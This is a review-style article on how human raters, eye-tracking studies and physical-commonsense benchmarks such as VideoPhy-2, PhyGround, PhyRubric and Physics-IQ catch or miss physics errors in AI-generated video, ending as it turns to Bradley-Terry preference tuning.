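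When people looked for AI content in the generated clips, their eyes rested on each point for less time and moved further between points than when they watched normally. In one clip, a burning stick pops a balloon while elsewhere in the picture one stick in a rotating apparatus turns into two. People watching normally looked mostly at the balloon and then at its remains on the table, while those looking for AI content spread their attention more widely and looked more at the apparatus.

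The instruction may not be the only cause of this. Everyone did the detection task second, so practice or tiredness could have affected their eye movements. The first task also wasn't quite ordinary viewing, because someone who has to describe a clip in one sentence will tend to follow the main event. Even so, the balloon clip plausibly illustrates what happens in general rating work. A rater who has to decide which clip is better also has reason to follow the main event, and can miss an error off to one side.

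People judged 66.4 percent of the clips correctly. With equal numbers of real and generated clips, that is a Youden's J of about 33 points, within the range that untrained viewers reached on third-person clips in *Physion-Eval*. But these viewers answered a different question, whether a clip was AI-generated, and nobody had selected their clips for clear violations. They did better on the physics demonstrations (70.8 percent) than on the professional footage (62.0 percent).

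Some of the mistakes were linked to where viewers looked. In a clip with three balls, an orange ball rolls quickly across the picture while a tennis ball slowly turns from green to brown. Viewers who thought the clip was real had looked more at other parts of the picture than those who identified it as generated. Research on change blindness would predict this pattern for a slow change beside a fast-moving object, but this is one clip that the researchers chose as an illustration.

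After the session, the viewers described how they had tried to identify generated clips. Shi and colleagues classified 25 of the 40 as looking for specific anomalies, such as unstable objects or breaches of physical law. The other 15 relied on a general feeling, and mentioned artificial-looking textures or scenes that looked too perfect. Because the viewers were summarizing a whole session, we can't tell from their descriptions why anyone rejected a particular clip. But if a similar share of the *Physion-Eval* viewers relied on a general feeling, Reka's objection about the synthetic look has some merit.

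The other study, *Evaluating Visual Realism of AI-Generated Videos with Eye Tracking* (Shi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), tested what people gain from a second look. Its 40 participants watched physics demonstrations and Veo 3.1 versions of the same scenes. They knew from the start that some clips were AI-generated, and they saw each clip twice before judging it. The researchers compared where participants looked with a program's predictions of which parts of a video would attract the eye.

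On the first viewing, people mostly looked where the program predicted they would look. On the second they did so less, and the correlation between gaze and prediction fell from 0.600 to 0.547 for generated clips. In one generated clip, a glass dispenser pours grapefruit juice. Viewers first watched the stream, then on the second viewing paid more attention to the level of the liquid, which stays the same while the juice pours out. This conservation error is plainly visible, but the clip lasts only five seconds, and people seem to have needed the first viewing to take in the main event.

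Shi and colleagues suggest that people use the second viewing to search for anomalies. But the correlation fell at least as much for real clips, from 0.591 to 0.525, and those contained no physics errors. People may have been searching both kinds of clip, or they may have looked at something new because they had already seen the main event. Either way, they looked at parts of the picture they had passed over before.

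People looked at a smaller area of the screen when watching generated clips than when watching real ones. They were also more likely to return to the same places on the second viewing, and their eyes moved 17 percent less far between points. The earlier study had found almost no difference in gaze between real and generated clips. The new study compared the two versions of each scene directly and included a second viewing, which may have made it more sensitive.

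The researchers then showed 300 clips from five other models, including Sora 2 and Kling 3.0, to 50 more people to test whether gaze could predict how realistic a clip seems. A program that used only eye-tracking data predicted whether a clip's average realism rating was above the midpoint with 71.3 percent accuracy, compared with 60.0 percent for a program that used automatic measures of video quality. The most useful predictor was how closely a viewer's gaze matched across two viewings of a clip. With data from a single viewer, accuracy was only about 56 percent. Because the program predicted people's impressions, an error that no viewer noticed would not count against a clip's realism here either.

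The first group of 40 judged 78.4 percent of clips correctly after two viewings, compared with 70.8 percent for the physics demonstrations in the earlier study, where people saw each clip once. The studies used different people and partly different scenes, so the second viewing may not explain the whole difference. A proper test would have the same people judge each clip after the first viewing and again after the second. If accuracy still improves, replaying every clip would be an easy way to catch more errors like the unchanging juice level. It would probably help less with a ball that comes out from behind a screen slightly too early, because even a viewer looking straight at the ball has to work out when it should have appeared.

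## Does an overall rating carry information about physics?

A rater who notices that the juice level never drops may still choose that clip, and the label won't show that the rater noticed. Researchers can find out how much a noticed error affects the overall score by asking the same people for a physics score and an overall score, then comparing the two.

### Physics scores and overall scores

In *Physics Question Scene Graph*, Pothiraj, Cho and colleagues (2026) collected human ratings of 195 generated clips. They made the clips by giving 65 prompts from Physics-IQ, a collection of filmed physics experiments, to Sora 2, Veo 3 and Wan 2.1. Annotators from outside the research team gave each clip an overall score from 1 to 5, and separate scores on the same scale for whether the right objects were present, whether the actions in the prompt took place, and whether the physics was realistic.

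| Score | Correlation with the overall score | Share of the variation in overall scores it accounts for on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | 0.44 | 19% |
| Actions | 0.66 | 44% |
| Physics | 0.85 | 72% |

(The shares add up to more than 100 percent because the scores overlap. A clip with no ball in it usually has no believable bounce either.)

So these annotators marked clips down for the physics errors they saw. Physics is unlikely to have ranked highest by chance. If we treat the clips as independent, the 95 percent intervals are about 0.81 to 0.88 for physics and 0.57 to 0.73 for actions.

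Physics probably counts for less in ordinary rating work, though. Every prompt in the study described a physics experiment, and when a ball and a block drop onto two pillows, there is little to judge except how they fall. The annotators also gave all four scores on one form, so the physics score was fresh in their minds when they chose an overall one. The study's 780 scores work out to one per question per clip, which suggests that the same person usually gave a clip both its physics score and its overall score. Someone who is harsh about everything would lower both, which would raise the correlation between them. But harshness would raise the correlations for objects and actions too, so it can't explain why physics stands out.

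The kinds of mistakes the models made may explain part of the gap. The researchers scored four models automatically, and the average was 0.93 out of 1 for objects and 0.57 for physics. If nearly every clip contains the right objects, objects can't explain much of the difference between good and bad clips.

The larger limitation is that 0.85 describes only the errors that annotators noticed. If an annotator misses a ball that reappears too early, the physics and overall scores both stay high, and the clip counts as another case where they agree.

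*WorldJen* (2026) used a vision-language model to score separate aspects of each clip, then fitted the weights that best predicted 1,653 human choices between clips. According to the paper, the weights have no meaningful interpretation. Good physics and sharp pictures may also come from the same models, in which case no method of this kind can show which of the two people wanted.

### Ratings of motion and temporal consistency

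Another approach is to compare clips that people rated differently for motion or timing but similarly for other qualities. *DynaCue* (Chen, 2026) did this with three existing sets of human ratings: VideoFeedback, VideoGen-RewardBench (from Liu and colleagues' project), and a set of ratings for clips made with the model Pika.

| Ratings | How the two groups differed | What Chen held equal | Clips per group | Single measure that found the difference most often in the smaller samples |
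|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoFeedback | Temporal consistency of 2 or 3 | Model, visual quality, amount of motion | 38 or 77 | Automatic dynamic degree (93%) |
| Pika | Average temporal consistency of roughly 2 or 3 | Visual quality, motion quality | 15 or 23 | Predicted temporal consistency (95%) |
| RewardBench | Preferred or rejected for motion | Prompt, visual quality, match to the prompt | 41 or 44 | Motion smoothness (93.5%) |

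Dynamic degree automatically measures how much motion a clip contains. DynaCue combines several measurements, including sudden changes in movement, frozen frames and automatic scores for appearance. It then shuffles the group labels thousands of times. It counts the groups as different if at most 5 percent of the shuffles separate the clips as well as the real labels do. Chen repeated this on 200 samples from each set and found a difference in 91 percent of the smaller VideoFeedback samples, 86 percent of the Pika samples and 80 percent of the RewardBench samples.

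People's judgments of motion therefore contain information that their ratings of picture quality don't, but that information differs between the sets. The temporal consistency score from VideoScore, a model that predicts human ratings, separated the Pika groups in 95 percent of the smaller samples but never separated the RewardBench groups. Raters who score a clip's consistency and raters who prefer its motion may be responding to different features, although the sets also differ in their models and raters.

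None of this is direct evidence about physics, because a ball that glides uphill with nothing pushing it can still move very smoothly. The measure closest to physics, a "physical consistency" score from VideoScore2, showed a difference in 9 to 20 percent of the smaller samples, when chance alone would give about 5 percent. Physics may have had little influence on the ratings, or the score may just be a poor detector, since it also failed to detect most of the faults that Chen deliberately added to other clips.

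The samples are also small, and the 200 repeats reuse many of the same clips. In the largest RewardBench samples, 29 of the 44 pairs appear every time. Raters had called those pairs equal in visual quality, but an automatic image-quality score differed between the groups in 76 percent of the largest samples. Some of the apparent preference for motion may therefore have been a preference for a cleaner picture.

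### Labels for the errors people notice

In *GeneVA*, Kang, Silva and colleagues (2025) asked people to point out errors in generated video. Their dataset has 16,356 clips made by Sora, Pika and VideoCrafter2 from 5,452 prompts written by real users. Paid participants from the research website Prolific first watched a whole clip. They could then move back and forth in it, choose a category for each error (shape, motion, physics, visual artifacts or other), describe it in their own words and draw a box around it. Afterward, they rated the clip's visual quality and its match to the prompt from 1 to 7.

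The researchers allowed at most five labels per clip. People in their pilot tests had disagreed about what counted as an error, and the researchers wanted the errors a typical viewer would notice rather than everything a close inspection could find. That is sensible for a dataset about what bothers viewers, but it means GeneVA leaves out faint errors by design, so a clip without labels is not necessarily physically correct.

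The limit probably excluded few errors, because people labelled only about one per clip on average. The instruction to concentrate on noticeable errors likely had more effect. Sora clips that matched their prompts averaged 0.81 labels, so at least 19 percent of them had none. Some of these unlabelled clips presumably had no errors, and in others the volunteer may have missed an error or thought it too small to report. Only one person labelled each clip, so there is no second set of labels to help tell these cases apart.

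Clips rated higher for visual quality had slightly less of their area inside error boxes. The correlation was −0.26 overall and only −0.13 for Sora, which seems to conflict with the 0.85 from Pothiraj and colleagues. But area is a crude measure of how bad an error is. A box around a slightly blurred wall covers far more of the picture than one around a vanishing coin, and volunteers didn't have to draw boxes. They were also rating visual quality, so they had no particular reason to lower a score for bad physics.

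### Public voting arenas

Public arenas ask a broader question. Arena (2026), formerly LMArena, asks visitors to "vote on which you prefer" and does not ask separately about physics. LMArena's *Text-to-Video Arena* (2025) listed 105,821 votes for 23 models in December 2025. Developers cite arena rankings. *Seedance 2.0* (2026), ByteDance's report on its own video model, gives the model's first places on Arena and describes the vote as a single preference covering visual quality, realistic motion, temporal coherence and match to the prompt. *Waver* (2025) reports third places in a competing arena run by Artificial Analysis.

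Artificial Analysis no longer counts public votes. According to its *Video Generation Benchmarking Methodology*, screened evaluators watch each clip for at least eight seconds and choose the one they prefer. The prompt categories include physics and spatio-temporal consistency, which includes objects that go out of sight and return. Each category gets its own ranking once it has enough votes, and evaluators see short hints about what the prompt is testing. The physics ranking should therefore reflect physics more than the overall ranking does, but it still records which clip people preferred rather than which one got the physics right.

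NVIDIA recommends its arena software for subjective questions that have no ground truth, such as which generated video looks more plausible. How plausible a clip looks is up to the viewer, but whether the ice gained volume is a matter of fact.

No published study appears to compare video models' public arena rankings with their scores on a physics benchmark. *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (2026) compares its results for image models with Artificial Analysis rankings, but for video models it uses VBench, an automatic test of visual quality. *PAI-Bench* (2025) compares its automatic scores with a ranking from human votes, but those votes come from its own study.

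A high arena rank clearly doesn't guarantee good physics. Pothiraj and colleagues chose their three main models partly for their high ranks, and in the automatic scoring Sora 2 and Veo 3 passed just under 70 percent of the physics checks and Wan 2.1 only 46 percent. (These figures are rough, since the better of two automatic judges they tested matched people's answers on only 65 percent of physics questions.)

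Visual quality is not a reliable sign of accurate physics either. *LikePhys* (2025) found almost no correlation (−0.05) between models' aesthetic scores and its measure of their physics errors. Among the three video models compared in *MMGR* (2025), Wan 2.2 scored highest for visual realism in sports scenes (96 percent) and lowest for physics accuracy (43 percent). If arena voters judge mostly by appearance, their votes may carry little information about physics, but nobody seems to have measured how much they rely on appearance.

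### Agreement is not correctness

About one in five comparisons in an Artificial Analysis session is a quality check, a pair that already has a strong consensus. The company throws out all votes from sessions that fail these checks. This is a good way to remove careless evaluators, but like the review of disagreements in Liu and colleagues' project, it can't expose an error that everybody misses.

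Suppose raters have to pick the physically correct clip from each pair, but the error is a ball that comes out from behind a screen slightly too early, and none of them can see it. They all go by the lighting instead. If the lighting has nothing to do with the physics, they will be right about half the time, yet they may agree on every pair. Now suppose that each rater is right 80 percent of the time and that their mistakes are independent. Two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong:

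0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

They agree on only 68 percent of pairs, even though they are far more accurate. Measures of agreement that correct for chance also compare raters only with each other.

Published agreement figures measure whether raters are consistent, not whether they are correct. In a pilot for *Physics Question Scene Graph*, three people scored each of 50 clips. Their Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, was 0.54 for physics and 0.59 to 0.64 for the other scores. Pothiraj and colleagues think agreement on physics was lower because people become more opinionated when a clip badly breaks physical laws. Another possibility is that some annotators saw errors that others missed, in which case averaging their scores loses useful information. The same limit applies to the split-half correlation of 0.907 for physics rankings in *PhyGround*,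 a benchmark with separate questions for separate physical laws.

The way researchers count ties can hide disagreement. *PhyMotion* (2026), which asks separate questions about body structure, balance and movement, counts two annotators as disagreeing only if they choose opposite clips. If one sees a foot pass through the floor and votes against that clip, while the other sees nothing wrong and calls a tie, the paper counts them as agreeing.

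Automatic judges can share blind spots too. *Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies* (2026) measured how much the errors of different video models overlap on a physical prediction test, using a scale on which 1 would mean identical errors. The overlap was 0.41 between models and 0.26 between models and people. Agreement between two models is therefore weaker confirmation than it seems.

### Asking about physics separately

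Much of the problem seems to lie in the question raters are asked, not in the raters. Volunteers who compared clips for *Proprio* (2026), a method for making generated video more physically plausible, preferred its physics in 67.9 percent of comparisons when the clips started from the same image. Most of them had no preference on visual quality, so they could evidently judge the two separately. In *Phase-aware video generation for physics-grounded dynamics and interactions* (2026), people likewise rated Wan 2.2 and HunyuanVideo-1.5 as competitive on video quality but preferred the physics of the paper's own method.

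Questions about physics need careful wording. The "physics plausibility" question in the *PhysCtrl* (2025) study asked people to choose the clip that best matched the prompt and a red arrow showing the direction of a force. A clip could win by following the arrow even if the object then moved oddly.

People who rate physics separately can still get it wrong, so the best evidence comes from studies that check their answers against measurements. *HumanScore* (2026) collected about 1,200 responses from researchers in AI and biomechanics, each comparing two clips on one aspect of human movement. Their ranking of the models almost exactly matched a ranking based on measurements of the bodies in the clips. This is encouraging, but many of the raters were experts, and a ranking of models averages out mistakes about individual clips. In the Morpheus study, the judges' plausibility ratings closely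 followed tracked motion, which is evidence that people can also judge physics accurately in individual clips.

More specific questions seem to help further. Pothiraj and colleagues had people answer a list of yes-or-no questions about each clip, such as whether the pillows compress when the ball lands. The combined answers correlated with overall scores at 0.80, compared with 0.68 for three broad questions about objects, actions and physics. For physics alone, the detailed answers and the general physics score correlated at only 0.57. Raters who give a general impression can overlook details like the pillows, but the detailed questions cover only what the prompt implies, so the answers don't record other errors, such as a lamp that flickers in the background.

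A good question can get a rater to report an error they saw but would otherwise have ignored. It can also direct their attention, but it can't make a small timing error visible. *PhysInOne* (2026) first showed its 34 evaluators a reference video of the correct event. They then ranked 801 generated clips by written criteria, including the timing and acceleration of moving objects and whether each object kept its shape and identity. The reference gave them a better chance of catching a ball that reappears too early. But they might also mark down a correct clip for differing from the reference, even though objects in real recordings of the same launch can follow paths that barely overlap.

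## How do physical-commonsense benchmarks find errors that general ratings pass over?

When raters pick the better of two clips, they decide for themselves where to look and how much physics should count. In physical-commonsense benchmarks, researchers make some of these choices beforehand by writing prompts in which something physical has to happen, then asking people about that event. The questions have become narrower since 2024. Early annotators judged whether a whole clip looked physically right, while one item on a recent checklist is whether a desk lamp stays lit after someone turns its switch.

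### One physics score and a few named rules

VideoPhy, a 2024 benchmark, tested how generated videos show different materials interacting. Its annotators judged whether each clip matched its prompt and whether it followed physical commonsense, but they didn't record which laws it broke. Bansal, Peng and colleagues (2025) built a larger successor, *VideoPhy-2*, around actions. They started with more than 600 actions from collections of real video and dropped those with little motion, such as typing or petting a cat. That left 197, including playing tennis and bending an object until it breaks. A language model wrote 20 prompts for each action. In one, an archer draws a bow, releases the arrow and hits the bullseye.

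Twelve Mechanical Turk workers who had passed a qualifying test annotated the clips, three to a clip. They scored the match to the prompt and the physics in separate tasks, both from 1 to 5. In the physics task, they saw the clip without the prompt. VideoPhy's annotators had scored both at once, and Bansal and colleagues worried that knowing the prompt would bias judgments of physics. For example, someone who has just read that a ball bounces off a wall may well see a bounce where the clip shows only a blur.

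The physics form also listed rules, such as "the ball should go down", for annotators to mark as followed, violated or impossible to determine. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash described each clip and then wrote three rules for it, so the rules fitted the clip even when the generator had not followed its prompt. But a rule can only cover what is in the description, so if the description leaves out a board that appears from nowhere, the rules will miss it too. Annotators could fill such gaps by writing down other violations they noticed.

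A clip passes if its average scores for the prompt and the physics both round to at least 4. The share of clips that pass is called joint performance. In March 2025 the best model, Wan 2.1, passed on 32.6 percent of clips. OpenAI's original Sora passed on 23.3 percent, but the researchers tested it on only 60 clips, so its true rate could plausibly be between about 14 and 35 percent. Wan 2.1 passed on 21.9 percent of clips in a hard subset of 60 actions, which the researchers picked because another model, CogVideoX-5B, had failed all of them. When Bansal, Peng and colleagues presented the benchmark at the ICLR conference in 2026, the best result on the hard subset had risen to 47.7 percent.

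The generated clips broke about 40 percent of the rules about conservation of mass or momentum, but fewer than 20 percent of those about reflection or buoyancy. In one clip, a golf ball stayed where it was after the club struck it, and in another, a broken board appeared out of nowhere. People plainly saw these conservation errors, which counts against the broad claim in Morpheus that people can't reliably detect them. The 40 percent figure may be somewhat too high, because the researchers turned violations that annotators had added into further rules, and a rule that starts as a violation can only raise the figure.

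Physics scores had almost no correlation with an automatic measure of how attractive the clips looked (0.09) or with one based on their motion (0.002). A developer who improves only those measures can't expect the physics to improve. But the researchers didn't ask anyone which clips they preferred overall, so we can't tell from these figures how many of the errors a general human rating would have missed.

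### Thirteen laws and 459 annotators

Even a score for physics alone can hide errors. Water may pour and splash convincingly while the level in the jug never drops, and a rater has to account for both in one number. In *PhyGround* (May 2026), annotators score each physical law separately. Of the 13 laws, six concern solid objects (including gravity, collisions and the rule that solids don't pass through each other), five concern liquids, and two concern reflections and shadows. Each prompt tests two to four of them. For one of the liquid laws, annotators answer the question "Does the liquid avoid disappearing or appearing out of nowhere?" on a scale from 1 to 5.

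The researchers took 250 prompts from earlier collections and rewrote those that left the outcome open. "A ball rolls across a table" became a prompt in which the ball reaches the edge, falls off and bounces on the floor. Because the rewritten prompt states the outcome, annotators know what should happen and can more easily fault a clip that leaves it out. For each prompt, eight models then each made a clip from the same opening frame.

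The 459 annotators rated about 12.6 clips each, while by the researchers' calculation each of the 12 annotators in *VideoPhy-2* had handled 1,700. After that many clips, a person may be skimming or may have become very good at the job. The study didn't compare light and heavy workloads, so it can't show which effect is stronger.

Most of the annotators were not physics specialists. They came from selective universities in North America, took part for optional extra credit and worked on desktop computers. They first studied three clips scored as worked examples. The platform hid the models' names and shuffled the clips. Afterwards the researchers looked for people who gave nearly constant scores, gave every law in a clip the same score, rushed, never pressed play or differed from others by almost two points on average. They removed 107 people and kept 352.

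No rater was removed solely for disagreeing with others. This matters for subtle errors because the only rater who notices that a ball came out from behind a screen too early will disagree with everyone else.

To test whether the remaining ratings gave a stable ranking, the researchers randomly split the 352 people into two halves 100 times and ranked the models separately with each half's scores. The average rank correlation between the halves was 0.907 for physics and 0.928 overall. With only eight models, a few clear gaps between good and bad ones can produce much of a correlation this high. Individual annotators agreed much less. When two annotators rated the same two clips and neither gave the clips equal physics scores, they favoured the same clip 74.5 percent of the time. This is close to the 75 to 80 percent agreement in *VideoPhy-2*, though the two teams may not have calculated agreement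 in the same way. Having more annotators seems to have made the averages more stable without increasing agreement between individuals.

The researchers also use a calculation to argue for large groups. When they kept only 20 randomly chosen annotators, the models' average scores typically moved by 0.20 points, compared with 0.03 when they dropped 30 percent of the annotators. But 20 annotators contribute only about 260 ratings, or about 33 per model. If clips typically differ from their model's average by one point, an average of 33 ratings will vary by about 0.17 points even if every annotator is flawless. So most of the instability probably comes from having few ratings, not few people, and this is weak evidence against using 12 people who rate 1,700 clips each.

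Wan 2.2 and Veo 3.1 tied for first place with an overall score of 3.28 out of 5. Wan did slightly better on solid objects (3.23 against 3.12), while Veo did much better on liquids (3.65 against 3.18) and slightly better on reflections and shadows (3.69 against 3.55). The overall score wouldn't help someone choose between them for scenes with pouring water.

It's harder to say how far either model is from reality, because all 2,000 clips were synthetic and we don't know how these annotators would have scored real footage. People looking carefully for errors might give real footage an average of 4.3, for example, which would make 3.28 a better result than it looks.

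### A checklist for a desk lamp

Scoring each law separately still leaves annotators to decide how serious an error is. One person may give a flickering lamp a 4 and another a 2. In *PhyRubric*, Chen, Kang and colleagues (November 2026) try to remove this source of disagreement. Annotators check a list of specific statements about the clip, and a formula turns their answers into scores.

The researchers write a checklist, or rubric, for each of 245 captions before any model makes a clip from it, and use the same one for every model, so a striking clip can't influence the criteria. Each caption describes one everyday event and its outcome, such as someone turning a key switch on a desk lamp's base and the lamp coming on. Language models draft the captions and rubrics, and human reviewers revise them.

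Part of the rubric covers semantic adherence. The primary items are whether the clip shows a lamp with a key switch, whether someone turns the switch and whether the lamp lights. Secondary items cover details, such as whether the lamp is dark beforehand. A clip scores 5 if it passes every item, 4 if it fails only secondary ones, 3 if it fails one primary item and 2 if it fails more. A completely unrelated clip scores 1.

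Each physics item describes what should happen and lists the visible signs that count as a failure. The researchers also gave each item one of four severity levels, based loosely on the order in which infants learn about the physical world. The table shows shortened versions of the lamp items, with invented verdicts for a clip in which the lamp lights but three other things go wrong.

| What should happen | Severity | Invented verdict | Highest score allowed after a failure |
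|---|---|---|---|
| There is one lamp, it keeps its shape, and the hand passes through nothing | Fatal | Pass | 1 |
| Everything else in view keeps its number, identity and shape | Fatal | Pass | 1 |
| The lamp lights when the key turns, and only then | Core | Pass | 2 |
| The lamp stays lit | Core | Pass | 2 |
| The light reaches the shade and the desk | Major | Fail: the desk stays dark | 3 |
| The lamp and the things around it stay still | Major | Fail: the shade swings by itself | 3 |
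| Colours and background details stay the same | Minor | Fail: the shade changes colour | 4 |

A clip with no failures scores 5 for physics. Otherwise, the formula is:

physics score = max(1, lowest cap − max(0, h − 1))

The lowest cap is the smallest number in the last column among the failed items, and h is the number of failures that are major or worse. Here the three failed items have caps of 3, 3 and 4, so the lowest cap is 3. Two failures are major, so h is 2:

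physics score = max(1, 3 − max(0, 2 − 1)) = max(1, 3 − 1) = 2

The minor failure does not change the score. If the lamp also went out by itself, the lowest cap would fall to 2 and h would rise to 3. The calculation would give 2 − 2 = 0, which the outer "max" would raise to 1, the bottom of the scale.

A clip passes the benchmark if it scores at least 4 for both semantic adherence and physics. One major failure is therefore enough to fail a clip, but minor failures alone never are, however many there are. People can reasonably disagree with these weights, since a wall that shimmers throughout a clip may bother viewers more than a desk that stays dark for a second. But the weights are public and apply equally to every clip, unlike those behind a general rating.

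Annotators can also mark a physics item "not shown", so a clip that never shows the event earns no credit for getting it right.

An AI agent first looks at 16 frames spread across each clip, then examines the main event at the full frame rate. One of three human reviewers then watches the clip and keeps or changes each of the agent's verdicts. The reviewers changed 5.6 percent of the physics verdicts, and 61 percent of those changes recorded a violation that the agent had missed, usually a brief or small one. With about seven physics items per clip and over 2,400 clips, that comes to several hundred missed violations.

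Two reviewers separately checked the agent's verdicts on 150 clips and agreed on 95.3 percent of them. That figure probably makes the method look more reliable than it is, because both reviewers could see the agent's verdicts and reasons, and any mistaken verdict they both accepted counted as agreement.

### What the checklists found

Chen and colleagues tested ten models. For the two best models and the best open-source one, the table shows the percentage of clips that passed.

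| Type of event | Seedance 2.5 | Veo 3.1 | HunyuanVideo-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanics | 48.0% | 44.0% | 14.7% |
| Optics | 49.0% | 48.0% | 28.0% |
| Heat | 38.0% | 36.0% | 18.0% |
| Electricity | 56.0% | 38.0% | 4.0% |
| Visible effects of sound | 30.0% | 15.0% | 10.0% |
| Average of the five types | 44.2% | 36.2% | 14.9% |

The averages give all five types equal weight, although only 20 of the captions involve sound. If every clip counts equally, about 46 percent of Seedance's clips pass and about 40 percent of Veo's do. With around 245 clips each, that gap could be due to chance, but the gap between these two models and the open-source ones is far too large to be explained by chance.

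A clip can fail without breaking the laws of physics. Across the ten models, 16.9 percent of clips passed, and only 5.9 percent showed the event properly but got the physics wrong. The rest showed the event incompletely or not at all, and may also have had other errors.

The error counts include each type of violation once per clip and exclude clips that never showed the event. Of these violations, 41.6 percent broke core object principles, with objects appearing or vanishing, changing shape or identity, passing through each other or moving without a cause. Errors of permanence and count, in which objects appear, vanish, jump, duplicate or merge, made up 20.4 percent of violations and occurred in 14.7 percent of the clips. The most common type, at 24.0 percent, was a missing consequence, such as when someone presses a switch and nothing happens or the effect comes at the wrong time.

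Errors in object permanence and count were much more common in some models than in others, occurring in 33.3 percent of clips from CogVideoX1.5-5B but only 5.2 percent of those from Seedance 2.5. Missing consequences occurred in between 11 and 22 percent of every model's clips. A developer could use these figures to decide what to fix, whereas overall preference ratings would show only that Seedance was better.

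The choice of prompts also determines which errors a benchmark can reveal. An expected consequence, such as water rippling near a loudspeaker, was missing from 44.4 percent of the clips about sound but only 9.1 percent of those about mechanics, the main subject of most earlier benchmarks. *PhyGround* leaves out heat because melting and boiling rarely unfold within a short clip, so it can't reveal errors such as a block of ice swelling as it melts.

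A checklist can change what people notice in a clip. In the caption for one failed clip, someone presses the big red button on a toy fire engine and its roof lights start to flash. In the video itself, a light is already on in the first frame, but the finger doesn't reach the button until 2.3 seconds. Someone asked which of two clips looks better sees a finger, a button and a bright light, and has little reason to think about their order. Asking them whether the lights come on only after the press makes them compare two moments, and the error becomes obvious.

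Checklists help less with errors that nobody foresaw. Pothiraj and colleagues' questions can miss such errors because they cover only what the prompt implies. Chen and colleagues partly solve this by including in every rubric the same item about everything else in view. If a vase behind the lamp vanishes, the clip fails that item even though the caption mentions no vase. But if a fountain in the background runs uphill, no item in the lamp clip's rubric clearly covers the error.

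### Comparing a clip with a filmed outcome

Physics-IQ, which Saman Motamed and colleagues released in 2025, avoids human judgments of the clips. The researchers filmed 66 physical scenarios. A video model receives the start of a recording and continues it, and a program compares the result with what really happened. One of its measures, intersection over union, marks the areas that the objects occupy in each video:

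overlap score = area marked in both videos ÷ area marked in either video

The spatiotemporal version of this score also requires the areas to match at the same moment. A perfect match scores 1, and the score falls quickly as objects move out of place. A square box half its width too far to the right scores one third, and a box a full width too far scores zero, the same as one on the far side of the picture.

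This method can pick up errors that people can't see, because it doesn't depend on a viewer noticing them. If a ball rolls behind a screen and comes out a fraction of a second early, its position won't match the recording. But a mismatch isn't always an error, because two real recordings can also fail to match each other. When Tragoudaras and colleagues compared real throws with slightly different starting conditions, the throws overlapped by only 0.010 on the spatiotemporal measure, and real collisions overlapped by 0.021.

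The objection is strongest when the model gets only one frame. A photograph of a ball in mid-air doesn't show its speed, so many paths are correct, and the model has no way to determine which one the researchers filmed. With several frames, it could estimate the speed. A large mismatch with the filmed path would then be better evidence of an error, although the ball's mass and the friction under it might still be unknown. If the ball is dropped from rest, fewer outcomes are possible even with one frame.

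Physics-IQ compares a model's score with the match between real recordings so that correct clips aren't penalized for natural variation. Tragoudaras and colleagues reply that this variation depends on which recordings the researchers happen to make, and can be very large when hidden properties differ. By their own figures, two real throws can overlap by only 0.010, so a generated throw could reach the same level while barely touching the filmed path. This way of allowing for variation therefore also lets through many wrong clips.

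Bansal and colleagues have a different complaint, that it isn't clear how well Physics-IQ's scores agree with human judgment. That is a fair concern for a benchmark of physical commonsense. But poor agreement wouldn't necessarily be a fault if the aim is to find errors that people miss. To tell, one would have to know whether the program or the people had misjudged the clips on which they disagreed.

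### Errors that directed viewers still miss

The other benchmarks depend on human labels, though an AI agent prepares them for *PhyRubric*. They therefore miss errors that people can't recognise even when they know where to look, such as a ball that comes out from behind a screen slightly too early.

The benchmarks' rules also exclude many errors of this kind. *PhyGround* includes a prompt only if people could tell whether the outcome had occurred without going through the clip frame by frame. The physics items in *PhyRubric* cover the direction and order of changes but not how fast or how far they go. A ball that falls at a steady speed instead of speeding up would probably pass, because it moves in the right direction at the right time.

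These rules suit a test of everyday expectations and make people's answers more reliable. But a model could pass every item under them and still get speeds, distances and amounts wrong in ways that would matter to someone using its clips to train a robot. Automatic judges trained on the labels may well miss the same errors.

Optics may be an example of such a gap. Models do comparatively well on it in all three benchmarks. They broke few rules about reflection in *VideoPhy-2*, got their highest average scores for reflections and shadows in *PhyGround*, and in *PhyRubric* eight of the ten did better on optics than on anything else. Models may be good at light, but annotators could also be missing errors, since the untrained viewers in *Physion-Eval* had particular trouble telling flawed optics clips from real ones. Measuring the angles of shadows and reflections in the clips would settle the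 question, but collecting more ratings of the same kind would not.

The benchmark may also undercount small errors. Among the clips that showed the event, 52.9 percent had no recorded violation, 40.8 percent scored 1 or 2 for physics, and only 6.3 percent fell in between. Chen and colleagues conclude that physical errors are "all-or-nothing". Yet changes in the colour, texture or position of untouched objects made up only 7.6 percent of the violations in their study, while temporal inconsistencies were among the most common failures that the *Physion-Eval* experts recorded. The two studies used mostly different models and categories, which may explain some of the difference. But the AI agent looks most closely at the main event, and the reviewers found that the violations it missed were usually brief or small. The reviewers may have missed some too, and if so, too few clips received middle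 scores.

Chen and colleagues are also too confident about what people see unaided. In one of their clips, someone stirs mustard and ketchup together. Between 1.50 and 1.62 seconds, the sauce becomes fully mixed and the spoon jumps to a new place. They call this a violation that "any viewer would notice at a glance". Some surely would, since nothing hides the jump. But the spoon is already moving, the change takes about an eighth of a second, and they didn't show the clip to anyone who wasn't looking for errors.

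Researchers could measure which errors the benchmarks' annotators miss by mixing in simulated clips with a known violation, such as a ball that emerges from behind a screen 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5 seconds early, and counting how often annotators catch each one. Correct versions of the same clips would show how often annotators report errors that aren't there. A separate group could choose between pairs of the benchmarks' clips on overall preference alone. Counting the violations in the clips they prefer would show how much bad physics general ratings reward.

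## What does preference tuning do with an error that raters do not see?

A benchmark's annotators may record that an object vanished, but their answers change a model only if developers train on them. Preference tuning normally uses votes on which clip is better, and the voters may not have noticed that the object vanished. The effect of tuning on the error then depends on how the votes change the network.

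### From votes to rewards

Most methods start from the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for analysing paired comparisons. It gives every clip a hidden score, called its reward, and assumes that the clip with the higher reward wins more often:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here P(A beats B) is the probability that a rater prefers clip A to clip B when both come from the same prompt, and r(A) and r(B) are the clips' rewards. σ is the sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. A clip wins 50 percent of the time when the two rewards are equal, 73 percent when its reward is one point higher, and 88 percent when its reward is two points higher.

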